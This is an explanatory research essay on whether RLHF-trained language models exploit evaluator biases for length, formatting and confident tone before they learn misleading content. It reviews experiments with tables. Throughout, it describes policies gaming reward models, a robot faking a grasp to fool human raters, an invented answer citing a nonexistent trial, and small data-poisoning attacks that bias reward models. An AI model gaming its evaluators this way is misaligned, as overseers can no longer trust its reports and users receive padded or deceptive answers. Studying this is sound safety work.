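# Length and style exploitation as the first evaluator errors that RLHF policies exploit

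## What does it mean to exploit an evaluator's error, and what would "first" mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and training pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. Developers use the method where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. Its weakness is that the score only approximates quality. If people tend to pick the longer of two equally correct answers, the score will rise with length, and a language model can raise its score by writing more without being right more often.

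A policy can exploit an evaluator's errors through presentation, such as length, headings, bullet points or an assured tone, or through content that leads the evaluator to accept a wrong answer. One hypothesis is that a policy learns to exploit presentation first, and uses misleading content only later or under heavier optimisation. If so, a model whose training stopped early might be wordy without being deceptive. Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how the optimisation works and on what "first" means.

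### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual RLHF pipeline in three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The result is the reference policy, where a "policy" is a model that assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Labellers then compare answers from this model, and the developers fit a reward model to their choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the policy so that its answers score higher on the reward model.

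*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that about 40 contractors supplied the data by ranking between four and nine answers at a time, over some 33,000 prompts. They agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, so the data contain a good deal of noise and personal taste.

The reward model rests on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts scores into choice probabilities. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

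P(A beats B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Developers fit the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. Only the gap between two answers' scores matters, and it equals the log odds that the higher-scoring answer wins, so that answer should win 73 per cent of the time with a gap of 1 and 88 per cent with a gap of 2. If labellers choose the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 per cent of the time, the fitted gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and the score does not separate these points for length from points for quality.

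Raising the score without any constraint tends to produce incoherent text. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from the reference policy, and the objective for each prompt becomes

maximise: average reward − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

The KL divergence is the average, over answers drawn from the new policy, of log(new probability / reference probability). It is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. The KL coefficient β sets how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons for this penalty, including that it keeps the policy within the range where the reward model is valid.

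This objective has an exact solution. Write ref(y) for the probability of answer y under the reference policy. The best possible policy is

opt(y) = ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. In words: take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and renormalise. The proof takes one line of algebra, which turns the objective into β · log Z − β · KL(policy ‖ opt). The first term does not depend on the policy and the KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum lies where the policy equals opt.

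Because the reward sits in an exponent, a slight preference in the reward can produce a strong tendency in the policy. At β = 0.1, the longer answer's 0.4-point advantage multiplies its odds against the shorter one by about 58. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the scores, so values from different papers can't be compared directly. Optimisation pressure is often easier to follow as the tilt strength, t = 1/β. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses β for this inverse quantity, so a larger β in its formulas means more pressure.

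Actual training only approaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues tested this with a known reward, a classifier for positive sentiment, which let them estimate the optimum by sampling. After 2 million training continuations, their policy still had a "significant gap from optimality", which further training largely closed. A policy whose training stops before that gap closes is only partly optimised, and the formula alone does not describe it.

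### Best-of-n sampling

Developers can also optimise without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, they draw n answers from the reference policy, score them all and keep the top one. With n = 1 nothing changes, and a larger n selects more strongly for high scores. Shapira and colleagues show that this too amounts to reweighting the reference policy. An answer that scores at least as high as a share U of the reference policy's answers gets a weight proportional to U to the power n − 1. This weight depends only on the answer's rank, whereas the KL-regularised optimum also depends on the size of the score gaps.

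The standard approximation for the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each answer is improbable and n is small enough that answers rarely repeat, as one would expect with long free-text answers.

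A nat of KL divergence represents different amounts of optimisation in best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable change in reward, and they warn against using KL to compare the two methods.

### True quality, the hurried reader and the score

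An evaluator error is a systematic difference between the score an evaluator gives an answer and the answer's true quality. RLHF has two evaluators, a person and the training reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes between what developers truly want (such as a correct answer), the verdict of a person with limited time, and the reward used in training. The person relies on shortcuts and overlooks subtle mistakes. The training reward imitates the person's judgments, so it inherits these weaknesses and can add errors of its own.

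Their programming task illustrates the levels. A program is correct if it passes all of a problem's unit tests, 34 on average. Students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct. The training reward checked only the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people tend to write a few simple tests themselves. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. A reward can therefore model the evaluator well even when it is a poor measure of correctness.

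An invented example shows how the levels differ within a single prompt. The question is whether antibiotics shorten a common cold. Answer A reads: "No. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics act only on bacteria." Answer B makes the same point under a heading, in five bullet points that repeat one another. Answer C claims that antibiotics shorten a cold by two days and cites a clinical trial that never took place. The numbers below are made up, except those in the last two columns, which follow from the formula for the optimum.

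| Answer | True quality (0–10) | Hurried reader (0–10) | Reward model score | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, correct | 9 | 7 | 0 | 70% | 44% | 2% |
| B: padded, correct | 8 | 7 | 1 | 25% | 42% | 40% |
| C: wrong, invented trial | 1 | 8 | 1.5 | 5% | 14% | 58% |

The reader has no preference between A and B, but the reward model favours the longer one because longer answers won more often elsewhere in its training data. The reader rates C highly because they have no time to look up the trial, and the reward model has learned the same weakness. Wen and colleagues regard errors of the reward model alone as less harmful, since people who recognise a bad answer can reject it. But they also list verbosity and assertiveness among the features of style that lead people to approve flawed answers.

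The distinction matters when interpreting experiments that compare a proxy reward with a "gold" reward. Gao and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work as their gold standard, in place of costly human labels. Such a gold reward represents the labellers' judgement, not the truth. An answer that fooled the labellers could therefore score well on both rewards, and the gap between them would not reveal the error.

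### Style, misleading content and knowing deception

A policy exploits an evaluator error when optimisation makes it give some answers more often because of that error. The policy does not have to plan this.

A stylistic exploit is a change in length, formatting or tone that raises the score without improving the content, as in answer B. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls exploitation of such surface features the most common form of reward hacking and distinguishes it from shortcuts that skip the work of a task. This claim is about how often such exploitation occurs and doesn't establish when in training it begins.

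Misleading content is any claim, argument or evidence that leads the evaluator to accept a wrong answer. Answer C is misleading whether or not the model represents antibiotics as useless against colds. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) similarly defines deception by its function, as a misrepresentation of truth that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient. It leaves out intent because the field has not settled whether attributing intentions to language models is useful.

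Showing that a model deceives knowingly also requires evidence that it represents the answer as wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) follows a definition of lying as making a statement that the speaker believes to be false, with the intention that the listener accept it. To establish what the model believes, it asks the model the same thing under a neutral prompt and compares the reply with what the model states under pressure. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) likewise requires both a deliberate attempt and a belief that the model itself considers false. *Telling FIBS* (2026) acknowledges that it is hard to say in general whether a model believes something, and accepts any of several kinds of evidence, including answers to neutral questions and low loss on training data that a model could predict well only by internalising the fact.

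A standard reward model bases its score only on the prompt and the answer, so an ignorant policy and a lying policy earn the same reward if they produce the same text. Evidence of knowing deception must therefore come from outside the reward. The InstructGPT team judged that they could not infer a model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true instead of whether it was honest.

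These categories overlap. Length is the usual example of a stylistic exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the reward gain in two of three settings to longer outputs, but they grant that a longer answer may also be more informative. Comparing answers at equal length helps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did so by fitting a regression that predicted labellers' choices from the policy's identity and the log ratio of summary lengths, then setting that ratio to zero. The policy trained on human feedback still beat the supervised baseline, so its summaries had become both longer and better. However, where the extra words carry useful information, this correction removes real improvement along with the padding.

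Tone is harder to classify as style or misleading content. "Certainly" is only decoration before a correct answer, but before a wrong one it also misleads the reader about how far to trust it. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models to rate separately how likely an answer is to be true and how firmly they could defend it if challenged, which a single confidence score would combine. The difference between the two ratings is informative, but both are self-reports, and the paper cautions that they do not directly establish an internal belief. For questions about order, a workable rule is that the change starts as style if training makes right and wrong answers alike more assertive, even though it does harm on the wrong ones, and counts as misleading content if assertiveness rises mainly on wrong answers.

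One early case fits neither category. The summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labellers preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some labellers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. If so, the policy exploited a human shortcut. Such a shortcut does harm only when it favours worse summaries, and here 29 of 30 news summaries were accurate, against 19 of 30 for the supervised model.

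### Three meanings of "first"

Most literally, "first" means at an earlier training step. To test the claim in this sense, researchers would save copies of a policy during one training run and measure each copy's style and how often it leads evaluators to accept wrong answers.

"First" can also mean at a lower KL divergence from the reference policy. This definition allows comparisons between runs with different values of β, or between different values of n in best-of-n. Within a single run, ordering errors by KL divergence usually gives the same result as ordering them by training step, because Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence rose throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when there was no penalty. The two orders can differ between runs. Ziegler and colleagues found that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite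 different divergences.

Either meaning still needs a measure and a threshold. In the antibiotics example at β = 1, where the policy is 0.16 nats from the reference policy, the padded answer has gained 17 percentage points and the misleading one 9. But the misleading answer's share has nearly tripled, while the padded answer's has less than doubled. Padding therefore comes first if we measure percentage points gained, but misleading content does if we measure relative growth. By β = 0.25, at 1.5 nats, the misleading answer is the most common of the three.

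In a third sense, "first" means noticed earliest by researchers, and the published record counts against the hypothesis in this sense. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This misleading exploit was learned from human feedback and reported three years before the summarisation work corrected for length. The dates are weak evidence about the order in which exploits appear in training, because they depend on which tasks people studied and what they could easily check. A viewer can see a hand miss an object, and counting words takes almost no effort, but Wen and colleagues needed 150 hours of human evaluation, and questions with known answers, to show that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing.

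Only training steps and KL divergence are relevant to a partly optimised policy, because stopping a run fixes both. Stopping early and training to convergence under a heavy penalty may produce different policies. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score at a given KL divergence was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted much like early stopping. But they measured the total score, and two policies with the same score at the same divergence can get that score from different features.

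## How much of the measured gain from RLHF comes from longer answers?

A rising reward curve doesn't show whether a policy has learned to answer better or only to write more. Singhal and colleagues tried to separate the two in 2023, and many later claims about length in RLHF go back to their experiments. They used PPO to train Llama-7B, Meta's small open model, on three datasets of paired answers. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to open questions. Stack contains technical questions from StackExchange, with the more upvoted answer in each pair counted as the better one. RLCD contains conversations with synthetic preferences, in which a language model wrote both replies in each pair, one of them under a prompt designed to make it worse.

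PPO lengthened the answers on all three datasets. The average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. The reward also rose, but these averages don't show how much it would have risen if the answers had stayed the same length.

### Comparing answers of equal length

Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after PPO by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. Within each bucket, they subtracted the reference policy's average reward from the trained policy's. They then averaged these differences, weighting each bucket by its total number of answers from both policies, to get the non-length reward gain. Dividing this by the total reward gain gives the share of the improvement that a shift towards longer answers does not explain.

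Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two length buckets, short and long. Before training, 80 of 100 answers are short and score 0 on average, while the other 20 are long and score 1, so the mean is 0.2. After training, 20 answers are short and score 0.1, and 80 are long and score 1.1, so the mean is 0.9. The total gain is 0.7, but short and long answers each improved by only 0.1, so the non-length gain is 0.1, or 14 per cent of the total. The other 0.6 came from writing more long answers.

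The table gives the actual results and those from a second set of runs with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the policy closer to the reference policy.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens, reference policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Mean tokens, standard PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Mean tokens, stronger KL penalty | 120 | 250 | 97 |
| Non-length share of reward gain, standard PPO | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
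| Non-length share, stronger KL penalty | 15.1% | 56.5% | 19.1% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset of the three with deliberate human labels, standard PPO raised the reward by 0.82 points, but only 0.02 points of that gain remained when answers of equal length were compared. Length accounted for about three quarters of the gain on RLCD and a little under half on Stack. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) summarises this work as showing that length explains most of the apparent gain in chat RLHF. That is a fair summary of the reward gains on WebGPT and RLCD, but it overstates the effect on Stack.

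These shares are rough estimates because the method needs answers of similar length from both policies, and on WebGPT and Stack the standard PPO runs left little overlap. Singhal and colleagues therefore added the runs with a stronger penalty. The 2.0 per cent figure for WebGPT rests on the few length buckets that the two policies shared. On Stack, the reference policy already wrote answers close to the limit of about 256 tokens, so PPO had little room to gain reward through length, which may also inflate the non-length share. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions may depend more on content.

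The length part of the gain includes any useful extra words, and the non-length part can include the effects of bullet points or a more confident tone as well as better content, so neither part measures quality directly.

### A reward for length alone

In another experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length/L − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer has exactly L tokens, regardless of its content. L was 156 for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. PPO otherwise ran as before, including the KL penalty. Simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models of the time, then compared the new answers with the reference policy's on 500 prompts per dataset. For another comparison, the researchers drew eight answers from the reference policy and kept the longest.

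| Win rate against the reference policy (mean tokens) | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO, learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO, length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| PPO, length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight samples | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward in every setting. Anything besides length that the reward model learned from tens of thousands of comparisons made hardly any difference on this test.

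Singhal and colleagues accept that their simulated annotators may prefer long answers, so they put more weight on the reward analysis. But a simple preference for length does not fit the last row of the table, because judges who only counted words would have preferred the longest samples. On WebGPT the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens, more than the 118 of the length-only policy, but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. On RLCD, too, the longer answers won less often, at 52 per cent against 64 for the shorter ones.

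Removing the KL penalty also halved the benefit on WebGPT and eliminated nearly all of it on RLCD, even though the answers became longer. Singhal and colleagues suggest that, because repetitive padding would take the policy far from the reference policy, the penalty may lead it to lengthen its answers by being more descriptive. If they are right, some of the gain from the length-only reward was a real improvement. The experiment then shows that the learned reward added little to a length target, but not that RLHF produced only padding.

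The difference in length on WebGPT may be the strongest sign of exploitation. The policy trained on the learned reward wrote nearly twice as much as the one trained on the length-only reward, 230 tokens against 118, but won only two percentage points more often. The learned reward continued to favour extra words that the judges hardly valued. The Stack results provide little evidence here, since every method ended near the length limit and won between 57 and 59 per cent of the time.

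Preference training does not have to lengthen answers; its effect on length depends on what the preferences favour. Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. PPO then produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with the reference policy's 203, and these beat standard PPO's answers 57 per cent of the time. They also trained a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated negatively with length, at about −0.3. PPO on that reward alone did not lengthen the answers, perhaps because a short refusal is often harmless. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, did however lengthen answers on the three original datasets, to 164, 248 and 68 tokens. A later section covers how reward models learn to favour length.

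### Did the less optimised runs rely more on length?

The runs with a stronger KL penalty offer a rough test of whether policies exploit length first, although Singhal and colleagues did not design them for this purpose. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.04 to 0.12 lowered the final reward on all three datasets compared with standard PPO, so these policies were less optimised. If a policy always exhausted the gains from length before it found others, length should account for a larger share of the total gain in these runs than in the standard ones.

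Only RLCD fits this prediction, with a share of 19.1 per cent in the less optimised run, which had the stronger penalty, and 27.2 per cent in the other. On Stack and WebGPT, the less optimised run had the higher share, slightly so on Stack (56.5 per cent against 53.4) and much more so on WebGPT (15.1 per cent against 2.0).

On WebGPT, the non-length gain was 0.03 of 0.20 points under the stronger penalty and 0.02 of 0.82 under the weaker one. Taken at face value, the policy found the small available non-length gain early and all the additional reward came from length, which is the reverse of the hypothesis. On RLCD, the non-length gain works out to about 0.12 of 0.61 points under the stronger penalty and 0.26 of 0.94 under the weaker one. Roughly two fifths of the additional reward there did not come from longer answers, so other features did become more important later.

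I would be wrong to read much into a difference between 0.03 and 0.02, however.

The WebGPT run with the 2.0 per cent share is the one with low overlap between buckets. The average rewards that Singhal and colleagues report elsewhere imply a gain closer to 0.4 than to 0.20 for the stronger penalty. The paper gives no error bars for the shares.

Measured by average length, however, the increase in length came early on two of the three datasets, RLCD and Stack. On RLCD, the policy under the stronger penalty had already reached 97 tokens, slightly more than the standard run's 94, with about 73 per cent of the standard run's reward gain. On Stack, it had 87 per cent of the standard run's increase in length but only 36 per cent of its reward gain, although the length limit there would make length level off early in any case. On WebGPT, it had 15 per cent of the increase in length and 56 per cent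 of the reward gain.

The conclusion about Stack therefore depends on the measure, much as it did in the antibiotics example. The comparison also uses finished runs at two penalty strengths, which may differ from early and late checkpoints of a single run. The results are evidence against the claim that policies always exploit length first, but they don't settle whether policies usually do.

### Correcting evaluations for length

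If judges favour long answers, a benchmark that relies on them will overstate the progress of models that exploit this preference. AlpacaEval, a popular benchmark, had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed that changing the prompt could easily change the result. One version of GPT-4 Turbo had a win rate against its own normal answers of 22.9 per cent when asked to be concise, 50 per cent when asked to answer normally and 64.3 per cent when asked to give as much detail as possible.

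Their correction uses a regression with three parts:

log odds of winning = model term + length term + instruction term

The model term represents how good the model is overall, and the instruction term allows for some instructions being harder than others. The length term depends on the difference in length between the two answers, and its effect levels off as the difference grows. After fitting the regression to the judge's decisions, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate how often the model would have won if both answers had been equally long. The length correction in OpenAI's 2020 summarisation work uses the same idea.

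With the correction, the three prompts gave win rates of 41.9, 50 and 51.6 per cent, so asking for detail now brought almost no advantage. Concise answers still did worse, perhaps because the correction was incomplete or because they left out something useful.

The correction also brought the ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, though the evidence for a difference was moderate (p = 0.07). If the Arena's voters had valued length as much as GPT-4 did, removing the effect of length should have made the two rankings less alike. The rise therefore suggests that GPT-4 gave length more weight than the human voters did, though they may well have a length bias of their own.

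The largest falls in rank were among open models trained with RLHF. One Mistral model that combined DPO with best-of-16 sampling dropped from 34.9 to 30.0 per cent and lost eight places. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, rose from 15.8 to 30.2 per cent and gained 20 places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's preference for length. This evidence is indirect because the models differed in many other ways.

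A correction for length can itself be exploited. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about equally long. The regression then attributed the truncated answers' poor quality to their short length, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 per cent to 25.9 per cent. Constraining the length term reduced this to 12.2 per cent, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

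In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) plotted score against length. They trained many policies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, under different settings and compared the highest score each method reached at each length. A method counted as an improvement only if it scored higher at the same length. Increasing the KL coefficient prevented excessive growth in length, but the policy stayed closer to its starting point and its win score fell. This agrees with the WebGPT run under a stronger penalty, in which both the added length and the added reward shrank.

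ODIN is a reward model with two outputs. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, while their sum must predict which answer people preferred. Chen and colleagues then discarded the length output and trained the policy on the other. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent.

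That small overall loss was measured on imbalanced test data, in which people preferred the longer answer in 66 per cent of comparisons. An ordinary reward model was right in 86.8 per cent of these cases, but in only 39.3 per cent of the cases where people preferred the shorter answer. ODIN raised the second figure to 45.4 per cent, which is still worse than chance. A reward model's scores can therefore have almost no overall correlation with length while the model still makes more mistakes when people prefer the shorter answer.

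Eight students also compared policies trained with ODIN against policies of similar average length trained with an ordinary reward plus a length penalty. They preferred ODIN at all three lengths tested, by a wider margin as the answers grew longer. The study was small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but a difference in average length could not explain the preference.

### Where length control stands now

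Leaderboards have since made such corrections routine. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, added a ranking that controls for answer length and several kinds of formatting. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a newer leaderboard, also based on human votes, that adjusts for response length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Because both leaderboards adjust for several features together, a change in a model's rank does not isolate the effect of length.

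The language models used as judges have also changed. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found verbosity effects about a tenth the size of those in 2023 studies, in a test of models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It used only one set of judge instructions and one way of varying length, and it warns against assuming that the bias has disappeared in other settings.

Other work from 2026 supports that warning. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), most of the models tested still preferred longer answers, though Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. The study tested separately whether a judge penalises added filler and whether it rewards a complete answer over a truncated one, because a plain word count mixes the two together. Claude and GPT-4o did both, whereas the Gemini and Llama judges tended to favour length whatever the content. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version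 of the same answer swayed judges of combined image and text input even more than the order of the answers did.

Reward models can also favor short answers too much. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found signs of overcorrection in reward models that developers had trained to have no length bias. A policy trained on such a model might learn to write answers that are too short.

A better judge alone does not stop a policy from exploiting its training reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. Average answer length on the Arena-Hard-Auto benchmark grew steadily throughout training, doubling from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With a modified reward that accounted for length, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while average length barely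 changed, at 1,178 tokens. The paper reports that this gain was comparable to or larger than that of standard GRPO, so the extra length was not necessary for the improvement on this benchmark.

In the modified run, length first increased and then decreased, which the paper interprets as the model improving quality first and removing redundant text later. The early growth may have been partly useful, so researchers cannot treat every early increase in length as exploitation.

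Answers can also get longer because of how the training loss is calculated, even when the reward measures correctness accurately. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, explains that when developers average the loss over tokens, longer correct answers can have more influence than shorter correct ones, and the policy learns to pad. A rise in length alone therefore cannot establish that the evaluator was at fault. A good experiment has to change the reward while keeping the rest of the training the same.

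### A frozen reward against an updated one

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal ran an experiment of this kind in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (July 2026). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. In this experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 example answers, and a simple classifier learned to distinguish them from the policy's answers. The classifier used eight features: ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, five measures of topic, and length. The more an answer resembled the examples on these features, the higher its reward.

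This reward was learned from examples that came from a language model, with no human comparisons of answers. Length was also one of only eight inputs, so it influenced the score more directly than it would in an ordinary reward model that reads the text. The study shows how a policy can exploit a learned reward, but its numbers should not be used to estimate how much RLHF lengthens answers.

Wiliński and colleagues trained two policies from the same fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B. They froze the reward classifier at the start of one run, and in the other they kept refitting it to distinguish the examples from the policy's recent answers. Between the first and last 50 training steps, average answer length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens with the frozen classifier and from 553 to 648 with the updated one. The examples averaged only 532 tokens. Both runs used the same optimisation method, so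 a quirk in how the loss was averaged would not readily explain the difference.

By the end, the frozen classifier rated the policy's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own in over 90 per cent of comparisons, but the quality of the answers had fallen. A separate judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared each policy with the original Qwen model. The fine-tuned policy won 79.0 per cent of these comparisons before reinforcement learning, but only 58.1 per cent after training on the frozen reward. The policy trained on the updated reward won 85.8 per cent. When Wiliński and colleagues removed length from the features, the policy trained on a frozen classifier won 83.7 per cent, which suggests that length caused most of the damage.

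The frozen reward did not cause a comparable increase in length when training began from the original Qwen model, without the additional fine-tuning. The experiment measured length and overall quality but not whether answers misled the judge, so it cannot show whether the length exploit came before or after misleading content.

*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) shows that the same process can make answers shorter. The researchers trained models on mathematics problems, with rewards from a frozen model that estimates whether a solution is correct. This model gave lower scores to longer solutions even when they were equally correct, so the policy's answers became 35.2 per cent shorter. As the researchers removed more of this bias, the change in length went to −4.2, +12.8 and finally +33.6 per cent. They regard both the shortening and the lengthening as exploitation of the reward. With the full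 correction, the policy's accuracy on problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, rose from 21.2 per cent before training to 29.2 per cent, then fell to 16.2 per cent by the end. Comparing only the first and last models would have missed the initial improvement.

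## How much comes from formatting and a confident tone?

Besides writing longer answers, a policy can raise its reward by adding headings, bold text and lists, or by sounding more certain. No published study appears to divide the total gain from RLHF among length, formatting and tone. Researchers have mostly studied these features one at a time, and some of the evidence comes from reward models they biased on purpose.

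### Which formatting do evaluators favour?

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) counted how often bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative tone appeared in the winning and losing answers of existing comparisons. They use "affirmative tone" to mean an opening such as "Sure, here are five countries", not an assertive style throughout.

In about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, Zhang and colleagues found bold text in 7.6 per cent of winning answers and 4.5 per cent of losing ones, and lists in 38.8 per cent of winning answers and 31.7 per cent of losing ones. The gaps were wider in AlpacaEval data, where GPT-4 was the judge: 42.8 against 16.8 per cent for bold text and 61.7 against 50.0 per cent for lists. They conclude that people share GPT-4's preference for bold text, lists and exclamation marks, but not its preference for emojis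 and links. People did favour answers with emojis slightly, but only about 360 winning answers and 310 losing ones contained any.

These counts can't show that formatting won the votes, because better models may format more and the winning answers were also longer, by an average of 32 words in the Arena votes and 86 in AlpacaEval. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test in which they removed a feature from answers that contained it and had each evaluator choose between the two versions, with 200 pairs per feature. An evaluator that ignored the feature would pick the formatted version about half the time, though with 200 pairs the rate could range from roughly 43 to 57 per cent by chance.

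| Win rate of the version with the feature (%) | Bold | List | Emoji | Link | "Sure" opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Pairwise preference model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 27.0 | 28.5 |

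The evaluators below GPT-4 in the table are all open models with about 8 billion parameters, built to score or compare answers. GPT-4's figure for lists is uncertain, because the paper's own breakdown of wins and ties implies 71 per cent. Every evaluator favoured bold text, but they disagreed about other formatting. FsfairX chose the version with emojis only 15 per cent of the time, so it would tend to reward a policy for removing them. The formatting habits a policy picks up therefore depend on the reward model.

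OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX that other researchers trained further to remove several known biases. Its preference for bold text was weaker than the original's, but its preference for lists was stronger, at 84.0 per cent compared with 68.5 per cent for the original. ArmoRM, which rates several qualities of an answer separately, showed no clear preference for lists or emojis, but it still chose bold text almost every time.

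A win rate measures how often the formatted version scored higher, not by how much. ArmoRM's 98 per cent could come from a tiny but consistent advantage. Training depends on the size of the advantage, so we can't tell from the table how much reward a policy could gain by adding bold text. This test also didn't involve people, so the evidence about human preferences rests on the raw counts.

Formatting can reverse an evaluator's choice, at least between two acceptable answers. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples asks how long a shadow a 60-metre building casts when the sun is 22 degrees above the horizon. GPT-4 chose a more formal solution over a plainer one, then switched when the plainer one was given bold text. Both solutions gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers,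 including some with factual errors. Those could receive better ratings than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

### From a few hundred comparisons to a trained policy

Zhang and colleagues tested how much biased data it takes to give a reward model a preference for a formatting feature. They started with a set of at most 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every answer with that feature. They then added a small number of pairs in which the formatted version always won, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

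Without any added pairs, the reward model chose the bold version 57.5 per cent of the time. This rose to 61.0 per cent when added pairs made up 0.14 per cent of the data, 66.0 per cent at 0.35 per cent, and 88.0 per cent at 0.70 per cent (about 500 pairs). The preference for lists grew faster at first, from 51.0 to 71.5 per cent with about 100 added pairs, and then levelled off near 80 per cent.

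So few pairs were probably enough because the two answers in each added pair differed only in formatting, so a reward model could predict the winner only by scoring the formatting. In ordinary comparisons the content and length differ too, which weakens the signal about formatting. A share below 1 per cent is therefore enough for a deliberate attack, but it may take more biased labels to produce the same effect by accident.

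With best-of-n sampling, the reward model's bias carried over modestly to the selected answers. Zhang and colleagues sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat model, and selected among them with a reward model biased towards bold text and lists. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8 to 51.9 per cent, and the share with lists rose from 57.1 to 64.4 per cent. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without the added pairs.

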